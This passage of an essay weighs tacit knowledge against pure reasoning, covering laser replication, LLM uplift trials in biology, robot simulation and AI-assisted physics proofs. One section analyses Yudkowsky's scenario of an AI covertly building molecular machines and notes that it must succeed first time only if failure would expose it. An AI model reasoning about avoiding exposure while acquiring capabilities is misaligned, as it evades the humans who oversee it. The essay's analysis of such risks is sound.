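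Ryle thought a skill couldn't be learned by reading, because "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". For Stanley and Williamson, the beginner in the pool is missing a piece of knowledge that print may be unable to convey. Pavese's version suggests, more usefully, that written instructions are enough when the reader can already do every step. An experienced cook can make an unfamiliar soup from a recipe, but someone who has never held a knife will struggle with "finely dice the onion".

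Stanley and Williamson later conceded something to Ryle's side in *Skill* (2017), where they describe a skill as a disposition to form the right knowledge at the right moment. In cricket, a fast bowler's ball can travel at 160 kilometres per hour, which gives the batsman about 0.4 seconds. Good batsmen therefore start predicting its path from the bowler's arm movement, before the ball is released. Knowledge about this particular ball guides the stroke, and nobody could have written it down the day before. So even philosophers who think that skill is a matter of knowing facts don't expect all of those facts to be in a book.

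### Polanyi and the bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge". His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the claim that there are things "we know but cannot tell". People ride bicycles without being able to say how they keep their balance, and some ride very well with a completely wrong idea of how they do it. Riders do worse if they attend closely to each movement.

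The physics of balance isn't mysterious. A bicycle leaning at an angle θ stays up if it turns in a circle of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where *v* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 14 metres. At half that speed it has to be four times tighter. Polanyi had stated a rule of this kind in an earlier book and observed that it doesn't teach anybody to ride, since no one can do the sums while falling over.

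Engineers have built small robots that ride bicycles by measuring their own tilt and correcting it many times a second. The formula for these corrections is useless to a person, because people can't measure an angle and set a handlebar precisely in a fraction of a second. A robot can, so for it, knowing the formula comes close to knowing how to ride. Even if people can't put a skill into words, it may still be possible to write it down.

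Polanyi would probably reply that cycling is an easy case. He thought that doctors learn to recognise diseases, and naturalists to recognise species, only by practising under a teacher. The teacher can point at examples, but the pupil has to discover what they have in common, which the teacher can't put into words. Computers now recognise faces and many diseases from pictures. They learned from huge numbers of examples because nobody could write adequate rules. This supports Polanyi's view that rules aren't enough, but it also shows that a pupil can learn from existing data without a teacher.

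### Lasers that would not work

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in physics concerns a gas laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which produced powerful pulses from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. It was neither large nor expensive, and somebody who had built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how seven British laboratories learned to make it. He interviewed their members and those of the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several had tried to build the laser using only written sources, but none had succeeded. The ones who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone from one.

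Part of the reason was that the articles left things out. A member of the original laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to show that you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Even the people who knew most didn't know which details mattered. One physicist had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, and when it failed, they gave up. For one design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

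In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives a simple reason why lasers built from articles failed. People working from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, where a long wire had to connect it to the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser mounted the capacitor close to the electrode on a metal frame. A long wire has more inductance, which means that it resists rapid changes of current. The pulse has to be over before an arc can form in the gas, and the time it takes to build up is proportional to

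√(LC)

where *L* is the inductance and *C* the capacitance. Ten times the inductance makes the pulse about three times slower.

This explanation weakens the philosophical case considerably. People could have printed "Keep the lead short" once they knew it mattered. A theorist who had thought to ask about the wires could also have worked it out from known laws, without a visit. The laboratories were missing mainly a fact whose importance nobody had recognised. Collins himself accepted that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without even reading the articles.

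Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Experimenters may keep tricks to themselves. Two groups may pay attention to different details, so neither thinks to mention what the other needs. Some things are much easier to show than to describe. People may do something important without noticing. They also have abilities, such as speaking their own language grammatically, that they exercise without knowing how. A better reasoner could work out many of the unmentioned details by thinking, but it is much less clear that it could acquire abilities that nobody understands in the same way.

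His example in that paper is a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. A Moscow group had been reporting extremely long ringing for about 20 years, and nobody in the West could reproduce it until 1999. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and tiny losses of energy into the thread spoil the result. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague visited Glasgow twice, before they measured ringing that was long enough. During that period, they spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal the colleague had left them. The colleague then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. When an attempt failed, the physicists knew something was wrong, but not whether the problem was the thread, the crystal or the Russian claim. To work that out by thought alone, they would have needed facts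 about the crystal that were only in a notebook in Moscow.

### Novices in a laboratory

The laser builders were professionals using journals. Language models can answer questions and explain what went wrong, so they might convey more than an article does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for a kind of project that worries biosecurity researchers. One group could use the internet, including videos, and the other could also use the leading language models. Nobody gave the participants instructions, and they could try each task as often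 as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of them grew cells successfully (69% against 55%). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

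So few people completed the sequence that, even if the models had doubled the odds of completing it, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues also note that newer, specialised systems make fewer of the mistakes that the models made in 2025. The result is fairly good evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent experimenters, but only weak evidence that they were useless.

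The same kind of help looks far more impressive on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models did better than novices without them on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. This looks like Ryle's distinction in practice, with the models supplying facts and laboratory work requiring know-how.

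The details don't fit Ryle's distinction as neatly, though. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. But more than half of the novices with only the internet grew them without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that a video can demonstrate some of what Polanyi left to a teacher. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers about exact sequences and materials. These were errors of knowing-that, which correct text would have fixed. Everyone also had eight weeks of practice, so the trial doesn't measure what a person can do from reading alone.

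### Robots that practise in simulation

Robots provide a cleaner test, because engineers can control exactly what experience they have had. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk up to an object and pick it up, entirely in simulation, using more than 150,000 scenes with varied lighting, textures and camera positions. At first the control program copied demonstrations by a scripted controller, but its small errors led it into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, and more data didn't help. It then practised by trial and error in the simulation and improved a great deal. On a physical robot in rooms it had never encountered, it succeeded 73.3% of the time, with no real-world training data.

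Others report similar results. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated demonstrations with real ones. With 100 of either kind per task, the real robot succeeded about as often (43.3% for simulated, 46.7% for real). Simulated demonstrations are easy to produce, though, and with 800 of them the success rate rose to 66.7%. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a self-described feasibility study, two robot arms trained only in simulation succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials.

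So physical know-how doesn't require physical practice, which is a serious problem for the view that procedures can only come from doing the thing itself. The control programs still learned by practising, in a simulation that people had built from the laws of mechanics and from measurements, rather than by deduction from a textbook. Yang and colleagues built their simulated rooms from smartphone images of the real ones, and started from 45 demonstrations by people operating the simulated robot.

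In *HuGo* (2026), a language model wrote the robot's behaviour as program code, so the know-how was text. This worked because the robot already had a controller that could balance and walk, much as Pavese's account would suggest. For each of two tasks, the researchers gave the three programs that did best in simulation 15 real trials each. The best program succeeded in 93.3% of its trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, but other programs transferred less well, partly because the real robot followed commands for small movements less reliably than the simulated one. Simulation reduced the number of programs to test, but real trials were still needed to find out which ones to trust.

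Robots can learn skills in simulators because simulators model rigid objects and joints well. They model friction and contact less accurately, and for some properties of materials even slow calculations are too inaccurate to practise on. A mind could learn crystal growth in a simulator only if the simulated crystals grew, and failed to grow, as they do in a furnace.

### When knowledge is enough to act on

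Nobody needs certainty in order to act. Suppose that acting gains G if your theory is right and loses L if it is wrong, and that doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the theory has probability *p*, acting has an expected value of

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

How sure you need to be before acting without a test depends on the stakes. If you gain 1 when you're right and lose 9 when you're wrong, acting is worthwhile only if you are more than 90% sure, but if the gain is 9 and the loss is 1, anything over 10% is enough. The robots' 73% success rate is fine for fetching a cup, since a robot that misses can try again, but it would be far too low for carrying a patient downstairs.

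Often there is a third option, which is to test first. A perfectly reliable test lets you act only when the theory is right, so it is worth p × G before its cost. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 9:

| Probability that the theory is right | Value of acting untested | Value of testing first, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.99 |

At 95% confidence, acting is better than doing nothing, but a test is still worth up to 0.45. At 99%, it is worth only 0.09. A more capable reasoner will be sure of more things and have less use for tests, especially if they are slow or expensive.

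This assumes that the reasoner's *p* is accurate, and people are often wrong about how hard practical work is. Before the laboratory trial, subject-matter experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core sequence. The forecast for the language-model group was about five times too high. A better reasoner would presumably forecast better, but it can learn how far to trust its forecasts about a new kind of work only by comparing some of them with results.

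### Fifty untested steps

Most technologies take many steps, and errors add up. Suppose a process has 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance that all 50 succeed is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. To have a 90% chance overall, each step would need to be about 99.8% reliable, which means cutting the rate of error from one in 20 to about one in 475.

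Testing after each step raises the chance of success. If a test reveals each failure at once, and the step can be repeated with the same 95% chance, allowing one repeat per step raises the overall chance to 88%, and allowing two raises it to 99.4%. Finishing takes about 53 attempts at individual steps on average, while somebody who can only test the finished product would need about 13 complete runs, or 650 steps. The robot arms benefited slightly from this, since two of their 21 successes came after they detected and corrected a missed grasp.

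The 8% figure depends on assumptions that a capable designer could avoid. If the only uncertainty in all 50 steps is one fact they share, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is 95%. A designer can also build in slack. If the product still works when up to five steps fail, the chance of success is 96%, without any tests or improvement in the individual steps.

Repeating a step helps only if the next attempt can go differently. The builders of the laser with the long wire could have fired it a hundred times without getting it to work, because they needed to think of the wire and a failed test didn't show that the wire was the problem.

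### Making a new technology work the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example of what a far more capable mind could do is building molecule-sized machines. In a 2008 book chapter, he imagined an AI that works out which proteins would assemble themselves into simple machines, orders them from a commercial laboratory and persuades someone to mix them. Those machines build better ones, and he thought the whole process might take about a week. (The humans at the end of *That Alien Message* do much the same to their aliens, after reading some of the aliens' physics papers.) The scenario includes no long series of failed prototypes.

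Yudkowsky doesn't think people's first attempts usually work. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that humanity would have to make superintelligent AI safe on its first critical try, and he expects it to fail because engineers normally learn from failed attempts. So he accepts something like the 8% for human engineers. But he claims that a much better mind would make far fewer errors per step and would choose designs it could analyse. Here he relies on the engineer Eric Drexler, who pointed out in 1981 that designing a protein to fold predictably should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because the designer can avoid the hard cases.

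Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made an early version of the opposing case in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*. He argued that no amount of thinking about past experiments would produce a cure for ageing or a working fusion reactor, because most of the necessary data don't exist yet and living things take time to respond to treatment. In 2023, titotal examined Drexler's more ambitious proposals and found that people had designed many machine parts on computers but built almost none of them. On this view, even a superintelligence would have to spend a long time in the laboratory.

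Drexler's point about proteins has held up well. Researchers now routinely design proteins that don't occur in nature, and many of them fold as intended. Getting them to do a job is harder. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaProteo, a system that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. For seven targets, between 9% and 88% of its designs worked, and for an eighth, none did. If a machine needed three such parts, the chance that all three worked would be 68% at the 88% success rate and less than one in 1,000 at the 9% rate. Designers compensate by making many versions at once. With 24 independent designs at 9% each, there is a 90% chance that at least one works, but the designers have to test them to find out which.

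Earlier technologies show that a complex device can work the first time anyone assembles it. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a design that nobody had exploded before. Its designers skipped a full test because they were confident in the design and uranium was scarce. They were less sure of the plutonium design, so they tested it in New Mexico first. Before building the first nuclear reactor in 1942, Enrico Fermi's group had measured neutrons in about 30 smaller piles of graphite and uranium, and Fermi could predict almost exactly how many layers the reactor would need. In each case people had already measured the parts and the relevant nuclear reactions. The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded in 1954 with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers, who were very able, had made a single wrong assumption, that one kind of lithium would contribute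 almost nothing.

"First physical attempt" can therefore mean the first time anyone assembles the whole device or the first time anyone tests any part of it. Yudkowsky's view is quite plausible for devices whose parts other people have already measured, since most of the tests have then been done and published, and a good designer can leave wide margins. It is much less plausible for a device that depends on something nobody has measured, like the behaviour of that lithium. Molecular machines today look more like the second kind, though each new set of protein measurements moves them a little towards the first.

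The consequences of failure also matter more than either side usually allows. If failed proteins just sit in a beaker, the AI loses little, and by the threshold above, it should try designs it thinks will probably fail and learn from the results. It needs to succeed the first time only if a failure would expose it or use up something it can't replace. Critics who show that the first attempt would probably fail have not shown that the tenth would, and ten rounds of mail-order proteins might take months, while human researchers have spent decades.

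## What AI systems have established in physics by reasoning

Yudkowsky's protein designer is far beyond any existing system, but by late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the calculating in theoretical physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Anthropic's Claude Opus in recent papers. Claude Opus 5.5 also took 10 hours to recreate the core of a PhD thesis that had taken a Turkish physicist a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. None of this work involves a new experiment. Because the models start from known laws and a huge published literature, their record is good evidence of how far reasoning can get from that starting point, but it isn't evidence about Adam.

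### Fifty unpublished problems

AI models may have memorised the answer to any problem already online. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, therefore asked other physicists for their unpublished results, or for variations on published calculations whose answers nobody could guess from the originals. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains the resulting 50 problems. A typical problem would take a leading expert in the right specialty about a day, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer.

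One problem is to calculate the Page time of a model black hole in four dimensions, which is roughly when its radiation begins to carry information out. A published paper gives the calculation for five dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, deal with points where they break down, and solve them numerically. Two of the weaker AI models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

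OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially scored nearly 90% on the problems. Raju and his colleagues then gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It instead identified subtle errors in the human solutions, and the experts checked and agreed. The corrected score was 49 out of 50. The run cost $116, or about $2.40 per correct answer.

The jump from nearly 90% to 98% implies that the experts gave wrong answers to around four or five of the problems they had chosen. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of those answers, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day, and it has comments on nearly all of them. Deduction is reliable only if every step is correct, and physicists evidently make mistakes more often than their published papers suggest.

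Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once. A model that could solve 90% of such problems would score 49 or better about 3% of the time, so Astra's true success rate is probably above 90%, though it could be well below 98%. Without web access, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46, which suggests that they have memorised a large part of the literature. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result, and had advised contributors to publish important results instead of donating them.

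### Answers that graders wrongly marked wrong

Older tests had made models look much worse at physics. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level questions written by physicists. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists, most of them at Yale, examined answers that six such tests had marked as wrong. Only 12 of 250 answers contained a real physics error, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). The rest had been marked wrong because of faulty questions, answer keys or grading. For example, one question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave no marks.

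The specialists then repaired or removed the bad questions and tested the models again. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the three sets with original questions by experts came out like this:

| Test | Questions, before and after | Average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

The improvement on HLE-Physics is less impressive than it looks, because the score rose only as a result of the set shrinking. The model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the correction and about 91 afterwards. The specialists also examined only questions that the model failed on every attempt, so a bad question that it happened to pass could have stayed in. The other two rows are more convincing. CMT-Benchmark kept 49 of its 50 questions. On CritPt, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 questions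 the specialists examined, before any repairs, when they graded it against solutions they had derived themselves.

The models are very good at well-posed physics problems, and their earlier scores mostly reflected the tests rather than the models' ability. The Yale physicist John Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he told The News International that interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. He said it is "not clear yet" whether AI can do research from start to finish.

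### From a problem to a research project

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on physics research projects. Forty-two physicists turned their own past projects, which had taken about 270 days on average, into 56 tasks. The model gets a brief like the one a supervisor might give a student, and has up to 10 hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement the task's author considers essential. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 27.4% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. Opus got the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts.

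Physicists read all 168 attempts from an Astra run to find out why it failed. They blamed careless reasoning in 48% of the failures and poor judgement about what mattered in 34% (one failure could have several causes), but rarely gaps in physics knowledge. A typical mistake was circular checking, where Astra tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the checks could not reveal the error. Cavendish escaped similar circular reasoning because his apparatus moved further than gravity could explain, but someone who relies on reasoning alone has to think of the faulty assumption.

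In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered the assumptions of published theories and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without access to references, the models fully solved between 19% and 74% of the problems. Tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors persisted.

### A conjecture about fusion fields

AI has also helped to settle an old question about fusion. A stellarator is a fusion device that holds hot charged gas, called plasma, in a twisted ring-shaped magnetic field. Ideally the surfaces of equal pressure are nested rings, like the layers of an onion bent into a doughnut. If B is the magnetic field and p the pressure, a plasma at rest obeys

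(∇ × B) × B = ∇p,  ∇ · B = 0

The first equation makes the magnetic force balance the pressure everywhere, and the second means that field lines have no ends. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that, apart from special cases, smooth solutions with nested surfaces exist only if the field has a symmetry, such as looking the same all the way round the ring. Stellarators lack that symmetry.

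Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, proved in September that Grad was wrong. They drew up a detailed plan for the proof and used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 to fill in technical details. In their solutions the field vanishes along the central axis of the ring, which is no use for confining a plasma. Soon afterwards, Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, presented more practical solutions that GPT-6 Astra Pro had helped him discover. He confirmed every equation by hand. The simpler family works as follows:

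1. Start with a known field that is the same all the way round the ring. Follow a field line as if it were the path of a particle whose velocity at each point is B. In this field each coordinate oscillates like a weight on a spring, with accelerations −x, −y and −4z.
2. Stretch the whole picture in the x direction and squash it in the y direction. A stretched oscillation still has the same frequency, so the particle's accelerations are still −x, −y and −4z. But the ring is no longer the same all the way round.
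3. Those accelerations are minus the gradient of Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2. The particle's acceleration is also (B · ∇)B, so (B · ∇)B = −∇Q.
4. For any magnetic field, (∇ × B) × B = (B · ∇)B − ∇(B²/2). The magnetic force is therefore the gradient of −Q − B²/2, and setting p equal to that plus a constant balances it exactly.
5. Uniform stretching doesn't cut any field lines, so ∇ · B is still zero.

Landreman also shows that the pressure surfaces stay nested around the axis. A student could check the argument in an afternoon, yet nobody had found it in 59 years. Two other papers have already extended the results. Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) removed a remaining symmetry from Landreman's solutions in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, and *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) constructs solutions in knotted rings. Udinmwen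 (2026), in *'It's over, AI won'*, credits Google's Gemini 4 Argon with helping to overturn the conjecture in a few hours. That article appeared in October, after the two September papers, which credit OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Landreman finds it reassuring to know for certain that strongly asymmetric fields with perfect surfaces can exist in principle. But the equations describe an ideal plasma with no electrical resistance, and a balanced plasma may still be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. Somebody would have to analyse the plasma's stability and eventually build the device to find out whether a real plasma would stay in such a field.

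### What a proof checker certifies

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues also had the models write their proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the assumptions and every step of the argument, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whether a person or a model wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because a wrong definition of "nested" could make Lean certify a different one.

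Lean can't check whether a proof's assumptions are true of the world. It could verify a proof that SU(5) implies protons decay within a certain time, but SU(5) would still be wrong.

Chandra and colleagues list the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing water and air, among the open problems that AI agents have solved. OpenAI's proof, released in September 2026, shows that a flow obeying the equations can "blow up" in a finite time, meaning that some quantity grows without limit. Water consists of molecules, but the equations treat it as perfectly continuous, so a real flow would stop obeying them before anything became infinite. The proof establishes something important about the equations, including where they must fail to describe water.

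This is why AI's successes in mathematics don't carry over directly to physics. A correct proof is all a mathematician needs, but a physicist also has to know whether the axioms describe nature. Physicists have barely begun to write their arguments in a form that proof-checking software can read, so for now other physicists usually have to check the logic as well.

### A theory of quantum gravity

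A recent dispute about quantum gravity shows what that checking can involve. Physicists have no accepted theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, and the standard method of adding up quantum corrections gives infinite answers for gravity. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who made extensive use of GPT-6 Astra, proposed a new approach on 23 November 2026. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) starts from Einstein's theory in four dimensions, without strings or extra dimensions.

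The theory describes a region called a causal diamond. Take two events, one later than the other. The diamond contains everything that a signal from the earlier event can reach and that can still send a signal to the later one. Two cones of light rays form its boundary and meet in a sphere called the corner. The main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Einstein's equations restrict what the gravitational field can be on the light cones. Solving these restrictions leaves the quantities that can vary freely, mainly the gravitational waves crossing the cone and the shape of the corner.
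2. Chandrasekaran turns these into quantum quantities.
3. He defines a clock that reads how far light rays travel, by a suitable measure, between the early tip and the corner. Gravitational waves distort a bundle of rays and increase the reading.
4. He keeps only the states whose reading is below a chosen limit. Since waves can only increase the reading, the limit restricts both the area of the corner and the amount of radiation.
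5. He argues that only a finite number of independent states remain.

The last step matters because of black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole's entropy is

S = A / 4Għ

where A is the area of its horizon, in units that set the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant to 1. Entropy is the logarithm of a number of states, so that number should be finite, though one square metre of horizon already gives an entropy of about 10⁶⁹. Ordinary quantum field theory allows infinitely many states in any region. If Chandrasekaran's argument works, the finite number follows from gravity itself. He uses it to derive the Bekenstein–Hawking formula and a small correction to it. He also derives Einstein's equations with their leading quantum corrections.

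### Mogni's objections

Six days later, Mogni (2026) argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that two steps in this proof are not established.

Chandrasekaran has to show that at least one state has a clock reading below the limit. The increase in the reading depends on the square of the shear, which measures how much the waves distort a bundle of rays. Chandrasekaran keeps the fluctuations that quantum fields have even in empty space, because they ensure that the square is never negative. Mogni applies the uncertainty principle to two measurements of the shear over a short stretch of a ray, of length *h*. The two cannot both be close to zero, and the minimum for the sum of their squares grows as 1/*h*. Halving the length of the stretches doubles both the minimum for each stretch and the number of stretches in the ray, so the total becomes four times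 as large. As the stretches shrink towards zero, the lowest possible clock reading rises past any limit, so no state has a reading below it. Chandrasekaran's own estimate keeps the stretches at a fixed length, which avoids this problem.

Mogni proves this only for a simplified version of the theory, in which the waves are weak and the corner is a perfect sphere of fixed area. He leaves open whether the result also holds in the full theory. The natural fix is to subtract the fluctuations of empty space, as physicists often do. But the square of the shear can then be negative, so the clock no longer limits the area of the corner without some new argument. For a simplified clock of this kind, Mogni also proves that infinitely many independent states lie below any limit above the lowest possible reading. The simplified versions therefore allow either no states or infinitely many, while the theory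 needs a finite, nonzero number.

Mogni's other objection applies even if some states do exist. Chandrasekaran tries to show that their number is finite by cutting the diamond at the corner, adding up contributions from all the possible states there, and comparing the total with the uncut diamond. Mogni points out that in a basic version of this sum every state contributes at least some fixed positive amount, so the total is finite only if the number of states is already finite. Assuming that the sum converges therefore assumes the conclusion. He suggests that a properly defined probability for the uncut diamond could supply the missing premise.

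Mogni claims only that nobody has proved the number of states finite, not that it is infinite. The mistake Mogni describes resembles the circular checking that reviewers found in Astra's research attempts, but human theorists make it too. The comment doesn't show whether the model contributed to this one.

### Consistency, known results and new predictions

A theory like Chandrasekaran's can separately succeed or fail at being internally consistent, recovering results that physicists already trust, and making new predictions that turn out to be right. Mogni's comment is about consistency, which reasoning alone can settle. If somebody wrote the argument in Lean, a computer could check it.

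Recovering a known result is only limited evidence that an argument is right. An author, or a model that has read the literature, knows the answer in advance and may keep adjusting the argument until it gives that answer. Physicists have also derived the Bekenstein–Hawking formula from string theory and loop quantum gravity, so deriving it does little to favour one theory over another. Chandrasekaran's correction to the formula is a better test. It agrees with one that the physicist Ashoke Sen calculated by a different method, and Sen found that loop quantum gravity seemed to give a different value. But nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so this agreement is only between calculations.

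The recovered formula also depends on the assumption that the number of states is finite, which Mogni disputes. Getting the accepted answer does not show that every step was sound. For example, the calculated band gap of diamond was nearly right because two errors cancelled.

Chandrasekaran makes a new prediction about how the possible values of an area are distributed. The natural unit for these values is the Planck area, about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. This is roughly 40 orders of magnitude smaller than the cross-section of a proton, and far too small for any instrument to measure. General relativity, by contrast, predicted a bending of starlight that astronomers could check within four years. Chandrasekaran's theory is in much the same position as string theory, and anyone who trusts it has to rely on the kind of argument Dawid defends.

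### Whether a language model can propose new premises

This leaves open whether a model could come up with the premises of a new theory. In the position paper *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that today's language models cannot. He borrows a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine, in which a theorist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and compares those with experience. Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but he thinks that the jump itself requires abduction and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it.

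Zahavy argues mainly from how Einstein found general relativity. Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and might have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan instead of changing the theory. Einstein couldn't have deduced the axioms either, since deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks Einstein got them by imagining what a person would feel in free fall, or in a lift accelerating through empty space. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they could intervene, for example by cutting the lift's cable.

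Zahavy is right that a small prediction error gives a learning system little reason to rebuild physics. But Einstein also had a contradiction to work with, since Newton's gravity acts instantly and special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could find such contradictions in the literature, much as it finds bugs in code. His claim about bodily feeling is weaker. Dirac got the positron, which he pictured as a missing electron, from an equation rather than from an imagined sensation. Some major advances in physics have come from imagined sensations and others from taking the mathematics seriously, which language models are already good at.

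The results since January strongly support what Zahavy says about deduction and, less decisively, his doubts about the jump. Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics that an AI agent has made on its own. Their impression, which they say they can't quantify, is that agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details a physicist would consider uninteresting. The one problem in their set that no model solved required going from data to a law, since it gave a curve and asked for the differential equation that produced it. That is suggestive, but it is a single problem, and its solution also depended on a play on words in the question. In the fusion case, the models searched for solutions to equations that had been fixed for decades. None of this shows that models cannot make the jump. They became this good at calculation only a few months ago, so the absence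 of breakthroughs is weak evidence of a structural limit.

### A network that learned orbits without learning gravity

Zahavy also cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, published in 2025 as *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's law. The forces it gave were badly wrong. The formula that best described them was nonsensical instead of the inverse-square law, and it differed for each sample of solar systems.

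The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits and little else. Similarly, Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the planets fairly well for more than a thousand years without any law of force. AlphaFold 3 probably also relied on learned shortcuts when it put ATP in a binding site that no longer had anything to hold it.

Newton got the law from the orbits of real planets, so the result does not show that the law was missing from the data. Programs designed to look for simple laws have also recovered conservation laws from simulated paths, as Zahavy mentions. The network missed the law because of its training objective. Solomonoff induction favours short programs, but a network trained to predict the next position gets no direct reward for finding a short law if a collection of shortcuts predicts just as well.

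High scores on unpublished problems don't rebut Vafa and colleagues, because the problems come from existing theories that were covered in the models' training data. But the behavior of a small network trained only on orbits doesn't establish what GPT-6 Astra would do with the same data, since Astra has already learned Newton's law and can write a program to search for other laws. A fairer test of both Zahavy's claim and that of Vafa and colleagues would be to train a large model only on text written before 1907, when Einstein had his idea about falling, and see whether it arrives at the equivalence principle.

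## How theories and hypotheses from AI systems are tested

If a model trained only on text from before 1907 proposed the equivalence principle, someone would still have to test whether different materials fall at the same rate. Marcela Carena, executive director of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told the New York Times in November 2026 that theories have to be checked against nature, because a perfectly consistent theory can still fail to describe the real world.

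Her argument applies to people as much as to AI systems. It doesn't mean that every new theory needs a new experiment, since existing records can be enough to rule a theory out, as they were for Hall's law of gravity. New measurements are needed when the remaining theories make the same predictions about everything recorded so far.

### How a test separates two theories

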